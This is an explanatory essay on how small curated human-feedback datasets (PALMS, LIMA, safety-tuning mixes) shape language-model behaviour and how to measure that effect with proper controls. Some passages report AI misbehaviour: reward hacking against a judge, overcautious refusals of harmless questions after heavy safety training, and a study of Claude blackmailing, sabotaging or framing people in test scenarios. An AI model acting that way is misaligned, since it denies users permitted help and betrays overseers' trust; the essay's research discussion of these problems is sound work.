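# Measuring what small curated human-feedback datasets do to a language model's behaviour

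## What a small human-feedback dataset is, and what measuring its effect means

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word. It gains most of its abilities in pre-training, where it practises this prediction on an enormous body of text. Developers then shape how it answers people in a much shorter stage called post-training. Some of the data for this stage is human feedback, which can be answers people wrote for the model to imitate or people's judgments of answers a model produced. A *curated feedback set* is a small, carefully chosen collection of this feedback, with anywhere from a few dozen to about ten thousand items.

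Researchers often train a model on a curated feedback set and report that its behaviour changed, but it is hard to tell whether the dataset caused the change. Some researchers think a few hundred good examples can reshape a model. Others think the *base model* (the model before the training in question, which may already include some tuning to follow instructions) could already do most of what the trained model does. Others suspect that many reported gains are no bigger than the difference between two training runs on identical data. Kirk, Bean and colleagues (2023), in *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning*, surveyed 95 papers and found it unclear how to collect and use human feedback efficiently, effectively and without bias, especially where preferences are subjective.

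### How human feedback gets into a model

Human feedback takes three main forms: written answers, ratings and preference pairs.

Written answers are the most direct kind of human feedback. Someone reads a prompt (the text a user sends) and writes the reply a good model would give. *Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) then adjusts the model to give those replies higher probability, word by word. SFT trains the model the same way as pre-training, but on better-chosen text.

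A rating is a score for an existing answer, often on a five-point scale. A score gives the language model no text to imitate, so developers first train a *reward model*, a separate model that predicts the score a person would give. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the language model produces answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting too far from the model they started with.

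A *preference pair* is two answers to one prompt, with a label marking which is better. Pairs can train a reward model too. Training usually assumes the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between the two answers' underlying scores. Training then adjusts the reward model so that its scores make the recorded choices likely. *HelpSteer2-Preference* collected preferences alongside five-point ratings because nobody had released data that allowed a fair comparison of the two.

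*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI combined these steps to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Forty contractors wrote answers for SFT, which used about 13,000 prompts, and ranked model outputs for a reward model, which used 33,000. The reinforcement learning stage used another 31,000 prompts with no human labels, so human judgments reached the model at that stage only through the reward model's predictions.

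*Direct preference optimization* (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model on the pairs themselves. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that the following loss, the number that training tries to make small, pursues the same goal as the longer procedure:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,m(y_w) - m(y_l)\,]\big)\Big], \qquad m(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

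Here *x* is a prompt, *y_w* the preferred answer and *y_l* the rejected one. π_θ(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the model in training gives to an answer, and π_ref is the same probability from a frozen reference model, normally a copy of the model before DPO began. *m*(*y*) is the logarithm of the first probability minus the logarithm of the second, so it is zero if training has not changed the answer's probability and positive if the answer has become more likely. σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, β sets how strongly DPO keeps the model close to the reference model, and 𝔼 takes the average over the dataset *D*. For each pair, DPO measures how much more likely the preferred answer has become since training began, subtracts the same quantity for the rejected answer, and tries to make the difference large.

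Before the first training step, the model and its frozen copy are identical, so *m* is zero for both answers, σ(0) is one half, and every pair has a loss of log 2, or about 0.693. If β is 0.1 and training doubles the probability of a preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one, the loss for that pair drops to about 0.626.

The loss depends only on how the model has changed from its starting point. Rafailov and colleagues' method weights each pair by how wrongly the model currently ranks the two answers, but it measures that ranking relative to a frozen copy of the starting model, so at the start of training, pairs the base model already ranked correctly carry the same weight as pairs it ranked wrongly. Because only the gap between the two answers counts, the loss can also fall while the preferred answer becomes less likely, provided the rejected answer's probability falls faster.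 A falling loss is therefore no evidence that the model has acquired a new behaviour, and someone has to read its outputs to find out.

### How small is small

Among the best-known small datasets are those of PALMS (OpenAI, 2021), with 80 written answers, and LIMA (Meta, 2023), with 1,000. OpenAI's earlier *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) used judgments instead of answers. People picked the best of four continuations of a text, and 5,000 such choices were enough to make the model write in a more positive or more descriptive style. Labelers preferred the results to the original GPT-2's 88% of the time for the positive style and 86% for the descriptive one.

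A full post-training mix is far bigger than a small feedback dataset. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models, lists SFT mixes of 939,104 and 866,138 prompts. *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (2026) counts 2,152,112 SFT examples and 259,922 preference pairs in the newer Dolci-Instruct collection. A dataset of a thousand examples would be less than a two-thousandth of that SFT data. Models also write much of the text in such mixes. *Olmo 3* (2025), for example, describes replacing some answers from older models with answers from GPT-4.1. Datasets of new human judgments tend to be smaller. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), which is large for a human-annotated dataset, has just over 40,000 samples. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) describes using it in a model's reinforcement learning stage.

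"Training on a small dataset" can mean two quite different experiments. One trains a model on the curated feedback set alone, and the other mixes that set into training data hundreds or thousands of times its size. A result from one may not carry over to the other.

### The quantity to measure

Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, break the problem into three steps: choose training data, apply a learning procedure to it, and measure the model that comes out. The effect of a dataset is then a difference between two versions of that chain:

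$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}_{s}\big[\phi(A(D_{\text{cur}}, s))\big] - \mathbb{E}_{s}\big[\phi(A(D_{\text{cmp}}, s))\big]$$

*D*_cur is the curated feedback set and *D*_cmp is the comparison data. *A* is the training procedure, which covers everything except the data and the seed, including the starting model, the learning rate and the number of steps. The *seed*, *s*, is a number that fixes the random choices in a run, such as the order of the examples. The measurement φ turns a finished model into a single number, such as the share of its replies that a grader calls polite. 𝔼_s is the average over seeds, and Δ is the effect.

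Δ uses an average because the same data can produce different models. *Seed variance* is how much a result differs between runs that are identical except for the seed, and Ilyas and Engstrom point out that no choice of data can account for it. One can reasonably fix the seed and ask how *this particular model* would have turned out on other data, but the answer holds only for that seed. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) treats a dataset as determining a distribution of possible models, which Δ only summarises. For example, if a dataset made results vary more between runs without changing their average, Δ would be zero.

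With one run per dataset, the observed gap is Δ plus noise. If the scores of identical runs have a standard deviation of 3 points, the gap between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 4.2 points, even when the two datasets are equally good.

What Δ measures depends on the comparison data. A *control arm* is a model trained in the same way on comparison data, so that only the feature under study differs. To test whether careful selection matters, the natural control is a model trained on a *random baseline*, which is a random sample of the same size from the same pool. To test whether a set improves an existing pipeline, the control is the pipeline without that set.

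Sencar, Beka and colleagues (2026) made a pipeline comparison in *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data*. Over about a year, seven experts in Islamic thought produced some 2,800 example answers and 5,400 preference pairs, which the researchers added to a mix of 2.94 million examples and 195,000 pairs. They trained one model without the new data, one with the answers, and one with both. Three senior experts then compared the models' replies to 150 new prompts without knowing which model wrote which. The researchers measured the *win rate*, the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers one model's answer to another's. The model with the curated answers won 51.3% of the time against 14.4% for the baseline (the rest were ties or joint failures). Adding the preference pairs made a much smaller difference, with win rates of 28.0% with them and 20.9% without, which was not statistically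 significant.

That is a large difference from roughly a thousandth of the SFT data, and all three experts leaned the same way overall, although they agreed poorly on individual prompts. But each arm had only one model, so the significance test accounts for chance in which 150 prompts the experts wrote but not for variation between training runs. The study also had no arm with 2,800 ordinary answers on the same topics, which would have separated the effect of the experts' judgment from that of exposure to the subject.

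### How a before-and-after comparison misleads

Most claims about a dataset's effect rest on less evidence than that. In an invented example, a developer collects 500 judgments in which people saw two replies to a customer and marked the more polite one, then trains a chat model on them with DPO. An *LLM judge*, a language model that grades another model's answers, classifies 62% of the chat model's replies as polite before training and 74% after. The developer reports that the 500 judgments produced a gain of 12 percentage points.

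At least five other things could have produced some or all of it.

- Any fine-tuning at all might have done it. Five hundred pairs about cookery could also have shifted whatever made the original replies curt.
- The format of the answers might have done it. Perhaps the polite replies were also longer, and the judge likes length. In OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, labelers leaned towards longer summaries and the models drifted to the maximum length. Controlling for length cut people's preference for one model's summaries from 70% to 65%.
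- The base model might have had the behaviour already, needing only a line of instruction to show it. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) describes InstructGPT's training in much this way, as a process that "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 had but that prompting struggled to bring out.
- The seed might have been lucky. The developer ran the training once, or ran it several times and kept the best.
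- The judge might be lenient. When the developers of *LuxIT* (2025), a Luxembourgish training set, checked their automated judge, it passed 92.6% of samples where people passed 69.0%. A judge that is generous to everybody mostly hides differences, because it leaves little *headroom*, the distance a model can still improve before it hits the top of the test. Generosity towards the very thing the training added, such as flowery apologies, is worse, since it manufactures a gain.

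Now suppose the developer goes back and trains the missing models. The numbers are as invented as the rest.

| Model | Replies judged polite |
|---|---|
| Base model | 62% |
| Base model with an instruction to be polite | 70% |
| 500 curated pairs, the run the developer announced | 74% |
| 500 curated pairs, average over seeds | 71% |
| 500 random pairs from the same pool, average over seeds | 67% |

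Of the 12-point gain from 62 to 74, three points came from a lucky run (74 against 71), and five would have come from training on any 500 pairs (67 against 62). The remaining four (71 against 67) may come from the curation, but the random pairs differ from the curated ones in length and style, and the same judge graded everything. Ruling out those explanations requires a control arm with matching format and a different grader, preferably a human. Giving the base model a one-sentence instruction also raises its score almost as much as training on the curated data does.

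A real experiment came quite close to this one, although its data was rewritten model text, not human judgments. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, took 1,617 conversations, had the replies rewritten in a warmer tone with the same content, and fine-tuned five models on them. The warm models' rate of factual errors rose by 7.43 percentage points on average. This is an *off-target effect*, a change in behaviour that the training data was not meant to produce. To check whether fine-tuning in general caused it, the researchers trained two of the five models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold tone. Those models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. The effect of warmth was still about 7 points after controlling for answer length. Merely instructing the two models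 to be warm produced a similar but weaker and less consistent effect. For those two models, at least, the extra errors can't seriously be attributed to fine-tuning in general.

### Predicting ratings and changing behaviour

People who publish small feedback datasets often conflate the claim that the dataset lets a model predict how humans would rate answers it hasn't seen with the claim that training on the dataset changes how a model itself answers. Evidence for the first claim is about a reward model or a judge, and it can be excellent even when the second claim is untested.

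*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* is a clear example because it separates improving a judge from improving a model's reasoning. Its researchers wanted a model that could grade critiques of arguments in areas like philosophy and AI safety strategy, where nobody can look up the right answer. They used LMCA, a dataset from the AI safety group Redwood Research that Epoch AI describes as holding 1,461 arguments and 2,140 expert ratings. Training Qwen 3.6-27B, an open model, on a few hundred rated critiques lowered its ranking error on unseen ones in all five ways of splitting the data. On one split, the error fell from 0.1106 to 0.0758, and longer training on 262 critiques lowered it to 0.0532. A few hundred ratings can therefore make a better judge. The researchers plan to test next whether a model trained against that judge would reason better, and they expect trouble with reward hacking,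 where a model exploits the judge's weak spots instead of improving.

A reward model's accuracy at predicting human choices is a poor guide to how good a language model trained with it will be. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, flipped 30% of the labels in four preference datasets. The resulting reward models kept between 79% and 95% of their accuracy, but their confidence in their predictions moved towards 50%. Accuracy measures only which answer scores higher, whereas reinforcement learning uses the scores themselves, so bad labels can badly damage the scores while barely changing accuracy. *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports a similar gap after training. Reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 led to language models of about the same quality, and some of the top scorers often didn't help when they had been built from a different starting model than the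 language model. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) offers a partial reason, finding that some ranking mistakes do no harm in training and a few even help. The corrected accuracy measures it proposes usually track the final model's quality better, but the correlation can still be weak.

Both claims can be true even when the model doesn't behave as anyone wanted. In OpenAI's 2019 experiment, the researchers also trained GPT-2 to summarize, using 60,000 human comparisons. The labelers liked the results and the model's behaviour changed a great deal, but the model had learned to copy its source. On news articles, the share of summary sentences that did not appear in the source fell from 91.7% to 2.5%. The researchers had told the labelers to penalize inaccuracy but had not mentioned copying, and a labeler in a hurry can approve a copied sentence at a glance.

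## The view that a few hundred good examples change a model

The argument for small datasets is that pre-training on a large part of the internet already enables a model to continue a text in almost any voice, such as a careful doctor's or a crank's. Post-training then only has to make the doctor's voice the usual one, and a few good, consistent examples might be enough for that. OpenAI's 2021 announcement, *Improving language model behavior by training on a curated dataset*, argues along these lines that language models can produce almost any kind of text, and that fewer than 100 curated examples can narrow the range to what an operator wants.

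Small datasets are also practical. One person can read 80 answers in an afternoon, argue with colleagues about the bad ones and rewrite them, which nobody can do with two million. A hospital or a minority community with no research budget could write its own dataset.

People who think a trained model's behaviour comes mostly from the base model agree with much of this. The disagreement is over how much the *choice* of examples matters, so a fair test needs a control arm trained on different examples.

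### Eighty written answers

The best-known early test is Solaiman and Dennison's *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets* (2021). The two OpenAI researchers used GPT-3 in eight sizes, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They chose eight sensitive topics, such as health, terrorism and relationships, and wrote a position on each. Their position on human looks and behaviour, for instance, was that the model should oppose unhealthy standards of beauty and treat attractiveness as subjective.

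The researchers then wrote 80 questions and hired a professional writer to answer each in 40 to 340 words. Seventy questions covered broad subjects like history, science and government policy ("Why doesn't San Francisco build more housing?"). The other ten, including "What makes a person beautiful?", covered topics where the model had done badly in a first round. The researchers hired a writer because one of them had written the answers in an earlier attempt, and the resulting model wrote no better than its examples and seemed more biased.

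The experiment compared three models at each size: the base model, a "values-targeted" model trained on the 80 answers, and a control model trained on 100 snippets from books and Wikipedia. The control tested whether any well-written text would improve the output. Each model answered a set of new questions on the eight topics, three times per question. Human raters scored each answer from 1 to 5 for how well it matched the written position, without knowing which model had produced the answer. An automated tool, the Perspective API, estimated how toxic a reader would find each answer.

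The values-targeted models got better human ratings and lower toxicity scores than the base models. The control models' toxicity scores fell between the two, so good prose alone helped somewhat. The effect was largest in the largest models. However, the largest base model also had the worst toxicity score of the base models, so it had the most room to improve on that measure.

Solaiman and Dennison give the average human ratings for the largest model by topic:

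| Topic | Base model | Values-targeted model | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human characteristics and behaviour | 2.55 | 4.35 | 1.80 |
| Health | 3.20 | 4.56 | 1.36 |
| Political opinion | 2.38 | 3.58 | 1.20 |
| Relationships | 3.04 | 4.23 | 1.19 |
| Injustice and inequality | 2.79 | 3.87 | 1.08 |
| Abuse and violence | 2.86 | 3.93 | 1.07 |
| Sexual activity | 2.98 | 3.40 | 0.42 |
| Terrorism | 3.26 | 3.47 | 0.21 |

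The average gain across topics is a little over one point on a five-point scale, which is a lot for 80 answers. The model also seems to have lost little of its other abilities. Its scores changed by less than a percentage point on 11 of 18 tests of arithmetic, vocabulary and general knowledge, and the biggest drop was about two points, on adding six-digit numbers.

A looser test of word associations had odder results. The largest model's most distinctive word for men changed from "Hero" to "Computer", and its most distinctive word for Muslims changed from "Brotherhood" to "Heterosexual". These changes are hard to interpret, but they show that training on the 80 answers did not simply leave the model with neutral associations.

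Solaiman and Dennison suggest that larger models should need fewer examples for the same change in behaviour. Their main experiment can't show this, because they trained every size of model on the same 80 answers.

### Values or format

To find out how many examples they needed, Solaiman and Dennison trained the largest model on growing sets of questions and answers they had written themselves. They checked whether it punctuated correctly, whether it answered the question, and whether its answers were about as long as those in the training set. All three mostly levelled off at around 60 examples, so they set out to collect 70, and later added the ten targeted ones, for a total of 80. GPT-3 therefore needed roughly 60 examples to learn to write a tidy answer of the right length. The procedure did not measure how many it needed to pick up a set of values.

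The distinction matters because the GPT-3 of that experiment was a text predictor that nobody had trained to answer questions. Asked when to propose marriage, the base model answered like an advice columnist ("I get asked this question all the time") and spent most of its answer on saving up for a ring. Asked how to treat cancer, it produced something like a diet blog that was suspicious of doctors. The values-targeted model told the user to see a doctor and listed the usual treatments. That answer reflects better values, but it also imitates a different kind of web page. The guidelines for writers asked for "encyclopedic" answers and ruled out the first person, anecdotes and feelings. A model that learned only that register would seem less toxic and more even-handed on almost any subject.

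The gap between the values-targeted models and the control models combines the effect of the values with the effect of the question-and-answer format, and these data don't show how much each contributed. The values-targeted models were trained on questions and answers, the same format as the test. The control models were trained on ordinary prose, such as news and encyclopedia entries, with no questions in it. One of the control snippets is a single sentence about how demand for bird's nest soup threatens the swiftlet population.

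A better control would have been 80 questions about cookery or grammar, answered by the same writer under the same guidelines. Solaiman and Dennison propose another good control, a dataset expressing the opposite values. Comparing the model before and after adding the ten targeted questions would also have helped, since both rounds used the same format, but the published ratings are for the final set.

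Format probably isn't the whole explanation, because every topic had the same question-and-answer format, yet looks and behaviour gained 1.80 points and terrorism only 0.21. Of the five training questions that Solaiman and Dennison print in full, three are about human characteristics and behaviour (beauty, likeability and a boss who yells) and two are about a spouse who hits or cheats. None is about terrorism or sexual activity, the two topics that gained least. The new questions on looks also included "Who is the most beautiful person?", and the values-targeted model's reply resembles the training answer on what makes a person beautiful. This evidence is suggestive at best, because only part of the training set is visible and terrorism also started from the highest rating. Still, it looks as if the content of the answers did matter, and mattered most for questions similar to those in the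 training set. Solaiman and Dennison are more optimistic about generalisation, pointing out that 34 of their 40 test questions had no similar question in the training set.

### A thousand examples as the whole of post-training

PALMS adjusted a model's behaviour on a few topics. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) tried to turn a base model, the 65-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA, into a general assistant using only 1,000 examples, without a reward model or reinforcement learning. They expected this to work because of their "superficial alignment hypothesis", which holds that this kind of training mostly teaches a model which style and format to use.

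The researchers put much of their work into choosing the examples. They took 400 from highly rated answers on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, automatically discarding any that were too short, too long or written in the first person. Another 200 were wikiHow articles, 150 were stories from a Reddit writing forum, and 50 came from an existing collection of language tasks. The researchers wrote the last 200 themselves, in a uniform and helpful tone. They wanted the questions to be as varied as possible and the answers to sound as if one assistant had written them all.

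Crowd workers then compared LIMA's answers to 300 new prompts with those of other models. They judged LIMA's answer as good or better 43% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-4, 46% against Anthropic's Claude, 58% against Google's Bard and 65% against DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback. These percentages include ties, so GPT-4 won outright in 57% of cases. The result was still surprising in 2023 for a model fine-tuned on so little text. When the researchers graded 50 of LIMA's answers themselves, they rated half excellent and gave six a failing grade.

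Comparing LIMA with those rival products reveals little about the effect of its 1,000 examples, since the products differ from it in everything from pre-training onwards. A more informative comparison uses the same base model, LLaMA 65B, which Zhou and colleagues also trained on Alpaca, a dataset of 52,000 examples generated by a language model. People tended to prefer LIMA. But LIMA's data was better written, more carefully chosen and probably longer, since the filter removed Stack Exchange answers under 1,200 characters. The comparison therefore shows that 1,000 good examples can beat 52,000 mediocre ones, but it doesn't show what made them good.

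Zhou and colleagues tried to answer that with ablations, experiments that change one ingredient at a time. They used a much smaller model, LLaMA 7B, usually trained it on 2,000 examples, and had ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 Turbo) grade its answers for helpfulness from 1 to 6.

- **Quality.** Filtered Stack Exchange data scored about half a point higher than the same amount of unfiltered data from the same site.
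- **Diversity.** Stack Exchange, with its mixture of questions, beat wikiHow, where every question begins "how to". The researchers acknowledge that the two sites differ in other ways too.
- **Quantity.** Up to sixteen times as much filtered Stack Exchange data made no difference to the score.

The quality result is the most useful of the three for this view because it comes close to a comparison with a random baseline. However, the instructions to ChatGPT, which graded the answers, reserved the top mark for those that used headings, bullet points or numbered lists, and the filter selected for style and length as well as readers' votes. Some of the half-point difference may therefore reflect layout. The scores could also have stayed flat as the quantity of data increased because the grader stopped distinguishing between decent answers. The human comparisons support the claim that a small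 set can make a good assistant, but the evidence that this is due to quality and variety rather than volume comes from a smaller model and the same automatic grader.

A smaller experiment in the same work is perhaps more persuasive. LIMA's 1,000 examples contained no conversations, and in ten live chats it failed on 15 of 42 turns. A new version, trained from the base model with 30 conversations added, failed on 1 of 46. The share of excellent replies rose from 45.2% to 76.1%. This is a much cleaner comparison than the one in PALMS, because the added conversations changed the dataset by only 3% and both models had learned to answer questions in the same style. However, ten chats is a small sample, and following a conversation is closer to a format than to a value.

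The evidence on safety is weaker. The dataset included 13 examples of partly or wholly refusing a harmful request, and LIMA responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive prompts. Zhou and colleagues did not train a version without those 13 examples, so their effect is unknown. They evidently weren't enough to make LIMA consistently safe, since it recommended a sedative to a user who wanted to slip something into a barking dog's food.

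### A few hundred examples inside a larger mix

*Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues, 2023) supplied the missing comparison by varying the number of safety examples in the training data. The researchers added 0, 100, 300, 500, 1,000, 1,500 or 2,000 examples of safe responses to harmful requests to 20,000 general instructions from Alpaca, then trained the open models LLaMA 7B, LLaMA 13B and Falcon 7B on each mixture. The harmful requests came from a collection in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into bad behaviour. GPT-3.5 wrote the safe responses, mostly refusals, and the researchers checked them by hand, so the human contribution was selection and checking.

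This design deals with most of the format problem, because the model without safety examples had already learned to follow instructions from the same 20,000 examples. It also followed malicious instructions, and 44 of the first 50 answers the researchers read were unsafe. Harmfulness scores began to fall with 100 safety examples, and 500 to 1,000 were enough to reduce them substantially. The researchers summarise the amount needed as "a few hundred" examples, about 3% of the mix. Scores on three standard tests of knowledge and reasoning barely changed, and the pattern was much the same in all three models.

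Adding more safety examples did not always improve the model. After training with 2,000 of them, LLaMA 7B gave overcautious answers to more than half of 50 harmless questions that merely sound dangerous, such as "Where can I shoot a photo?" It had apparently learned to react to alarming words as well as to harmful requests. The main harmfulness score could not have revealed this, because the model that produced it had been trained only on attempts to provoke bad behaviour and tended to score helpful answers as harmful. Anyone relying on that score alone would have had little reason to stop before 2,000 examples.

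*MOSAIC* (Dou and Yang, 2026) reports the same trade-off in a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B. Training on a random mixture of safety and other data cut the success rate of one kind of attack from 76% to 1%, but raised refusals of harmless questions on one test from 7.2% to 18%. With a mixture of the same size, adjusted over five rounds, the model refused only 5.2% of those questions, but the attacks succeeded 15% of the time.

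Bianchi and colleagues also trained some models on harmful requests phrased as questions ("How do I break into a house?") and others on the same requests rewritten as instructions ("Write a step-by-step guide to breaking into a house"). The models trained on questions complied with harmful instructions more often. The measured effect of a small dataset can therefore depend on whether the test prompts are phrased like the training examples. This bears on PALMS, which used questions for both training and testing.

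The researchers also turned some of their test instructions into questions beginning "Do you think that". Even the model with no safety training answered these safely, though it obeyed instructions to write the same offensive claims. A test made only of questions would have shown little improvement from the safety examples.

### The view in 2025 and 2026

The idea is now close to conventional wisdom. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), a teaching text, compares LIMA's lesson to office hours, where a few words from a good teacher help more than days with poor materials. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a "quality-over-quantity approach" to safety and helpfulness data, with short training runs and frequent human checks.

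Striking recent evidence comes from Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why*, although Claude wrote the training data. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) wanted to stop Claude Sonnet 4 from misbehaving in fictional scenarios where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. Before this training, the model misbehaved 22% of the time. Training it on about 10,000 transcripts of an assistant behaving well in very similar scenarios reduced the rate only to 15%. When the assistant in the transcripts also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%, and using nearly three times as much of this data reduced it to about 1%.

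A set of conversations one twenty-eighth that size, in which the assistant advised a *user* facing an ethical dilemma, did just as well. The result depended on the quality of the answers. When the researchers skipped the last step, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles, the rate was 19%. Format can't easily explain this result, since the training data was ordinary chat and the tests had the model acting on its own with software tools. But what counts as a small dataset has grown, since the advice set contained three million tokens (words or pieces of words), four times as much text as LIMA.

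Other recent papers make more limited claims. *Less Data, Better Alignment* (2026) reports gains from keeping only the preference pairs on which several evaluators agree, but says this does not support "the broader claim that less data is always better". In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) tested how little expert feedback is enough for tasks like writing short stories and planning research, using a stronger model in place of the human expert. Training directly on the expert's scores took on the order of 100,000 gradings. By training a reward model on the expert's written critiques, they matched that performance with a tenth as many gradings for one model and got about 80% of the improvement with a twentieth as many for another. These are large reductions, but they still leave thousands of gradings. Another method, which put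 guidance drawn from the critiques into the grader's prompt, needed only about 3,000 gradings on the story task but recovered at most 35% of the improvement.

The boldest recent claim for a small human-rated set comes from Google's advertising business. In *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels*, Krause and Chang (2025) trained two small models to recognise ads that break the rules. One version of each learned from about 100,000 labels by crowd workers, and another from roughly 250 to 450 labels by experts. To choose ads for the experts, they looked for pairs that were nearly alike but that a model had labelled differently. They measured agreement with the experts by Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. For the model with 3.25 billion parameters, kappa was 0.36 with the crowd labels and 0.56 with the expert labels on an easier task,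 and 0.23 and 0.38 on a harder one. For the model with 1.8 billion, the expert labels made practically no difference (0.24 and 0.25 on the easier task, and 0.13 with both sets on the harder one), which fits the finding in PALMS that larger models gain more.

Even a tie is impressive when one dataset has a few hundred labels and the other has 100,000. But the datasets also differed in who labelled the ads, how the ads were chosen, and balance, since about 40% of the experts' ads broke the rules, compared with about 5% of the crowd's. Krause and Chang also tested the crowd-trained models on the experts' ads, which resembled the expert-trained models' training data far more than the crowd-trained models' own. And because the task was to predict human judgments about ads, the results are weak evidence of how a model would behave in conversation. Krause and Chang add that, in their experience,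 a small set reliably beats crowd labels only when its labels reach a kappa above 0.8, and their own experts reached 0.78 on the harder task.

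## The view that the base model does most of the work

According to the *superficial alignment hypothesis* behind LIMA, a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pre-training, and later training mostly teaches it style and format. Supporters of small datasets like the hypothesis because it implies that a thousand good examples are enough. But it also implies that a different thousand examples, or a paragraph of instructions, might have been enough, in which case the particular dataset explains little of the model's behaviour.

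Suppose a base model answers a certain kind of question well 5% of the time and rambles the rest of the time. In one sense it already has the good answer, since a sample of 64 replies has about a 96% chance of including at least one good one. Now suppose that training on 500 examples raises the 5% to 80%. The facts and grammar in those good answers still came from pre-training, and perhaps the tone did too, although a developer who measured the 75-point gain would naturally say that the examples taught the model something.

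A dataset can get even more undeserved credit if researchers test the base model badly. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu checked seven widely shared papers on improving reasoning through reinforcement learning. They compared each paper's score for its starting model with scores from the model's developer or from standardised tests. In most of the papers the starting score was much too low, and in quite a few the trained model did worse than the untrained one does under proper testing. They suspect mundane causes, such as poor sampling settings or answers in a format the scoring program couldn't read. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reports that putting questions into the official chat format sharply lowers the scores of some Qwen base models, so training that merely gets a model used to the format can look like progress in mathematics.

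### Instruction following from the wrong data

If pre-training supplies the abilities, training on data that doesn't teach a behaviour should sometimes still bring it out. Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested this on two base models, Llama-2-7B and OLMo-7B, in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*. They first trained each model on LIMA's answers without the questions, so the data didn't link answers to questions. They then trained other copies on one narrow task each, such as writing poems from titles or listing chess moves.

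An LLM judge compared each model's replies to general requests with replies from the same base model trained on LIMA in the normal way. A win rate of 50% would mean the two models were equally good.

| Training data | Llama-2-7B | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| LIMA's answers without the questions | 43.3% | 43.7% |
| Maths word problems | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| Poems | 22.9% | 21.9% |
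| Recipes | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| Short Python programs | 16.9% | 10.4% |
| Chess games | 2.1% | 6.3% |

The models trained without questions did nearly as well as the ones trained normally. Hewitt and colleagues found a likely reason in the base models, which already gave the right answer to a question a higher probability than an answer to a different question 80.4% of the time (Llama) and 74.5% of the time (OLMo). Normal training on LIMA did not improve these rates. The base models could apparently match answers to questions, but they gave even higher probability to text that wasn't an answer at all.

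The narrow tasks are a harder test, because a poem is a bad answer to most requests. The models trained on poems still wrote recipes and biographies when asked, and used the style of their training data only for requests that resembled it. Hewitt and colleagues also got a similar result without training, by adjusting the base model's word probabilities with three rules. The rules make stopping gradually more likely, discourage repetition, and change the probability of 15 words by fixed amounts. With these rules, Llama-2-7B had a win rate of 24.4%, about the same as after training on poems.

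These results make an untuned base model a poor comparison for any dataset of questions and answers, including the one in PALMS. But the table also shows that content matters. Training on chess had almost no effect, and the models trained on poems lost more than three-quarters of their comparisons with those trained on LIMA. Some of the ability might also come from instructions and answers in the pre-training text. OLMo's developers did not deliberately include any, but nobody outside Meta knows whether the same is true of Llama.

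### Measuring the hypothesis in bits

Much of the argument over the hypothesis comes from the lack of any agreed meaning for "superficial". Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, propose measuring it by the length of a computer program. The complexity of a task is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that reaches a given score on it. If the program can also use a trained model for free, the definition becomes:

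$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_{P}\,\{\,\text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\,\}$$

The superficial alignment hypothesis says that, for many tasks, reaching a target score from scratch would take a very long program, but a short program is enough if it can run and alter a pre-trained model.

Nobody can compute the shortest program, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues built many working ones and recorded their lengths and scores. Some programs put a few examples into the model's prompt. Others unpacked a compressed set of training examples and trained the model on them. The longest contained ready-made changes to the model's weights.

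On GSM8K, a test of grade-school mathematics, the pre-trained models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% without help. A program of 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, raised OLMo3-32B's score to 72.2%. A 151-kilobyte program raised it to 78.4%, and much longer programs hardly improved on that. For translation from English to French, a 3,992-bit program raised the smaller Olmo3-7B's score from 22.63 to 34.43 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations. Following precise instructions required longer programs, and the best scores took a little over 1.25 megabytes.

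The researchers also compared models before and after post-training. The pre-trained Olmo3-7B needed about 5 million bits to reach its best mathematics score, and the smaller SmolLM3 needed about 50 billion, or 6.2 gigabytes. After post-training, programs longer than about 10,000 bits made little difference to either model. Pre-training had put good performance within reach, and post-training made it cheap to get. (Both models' post-training data included the training sets for these tests, which may account for some of the change.)

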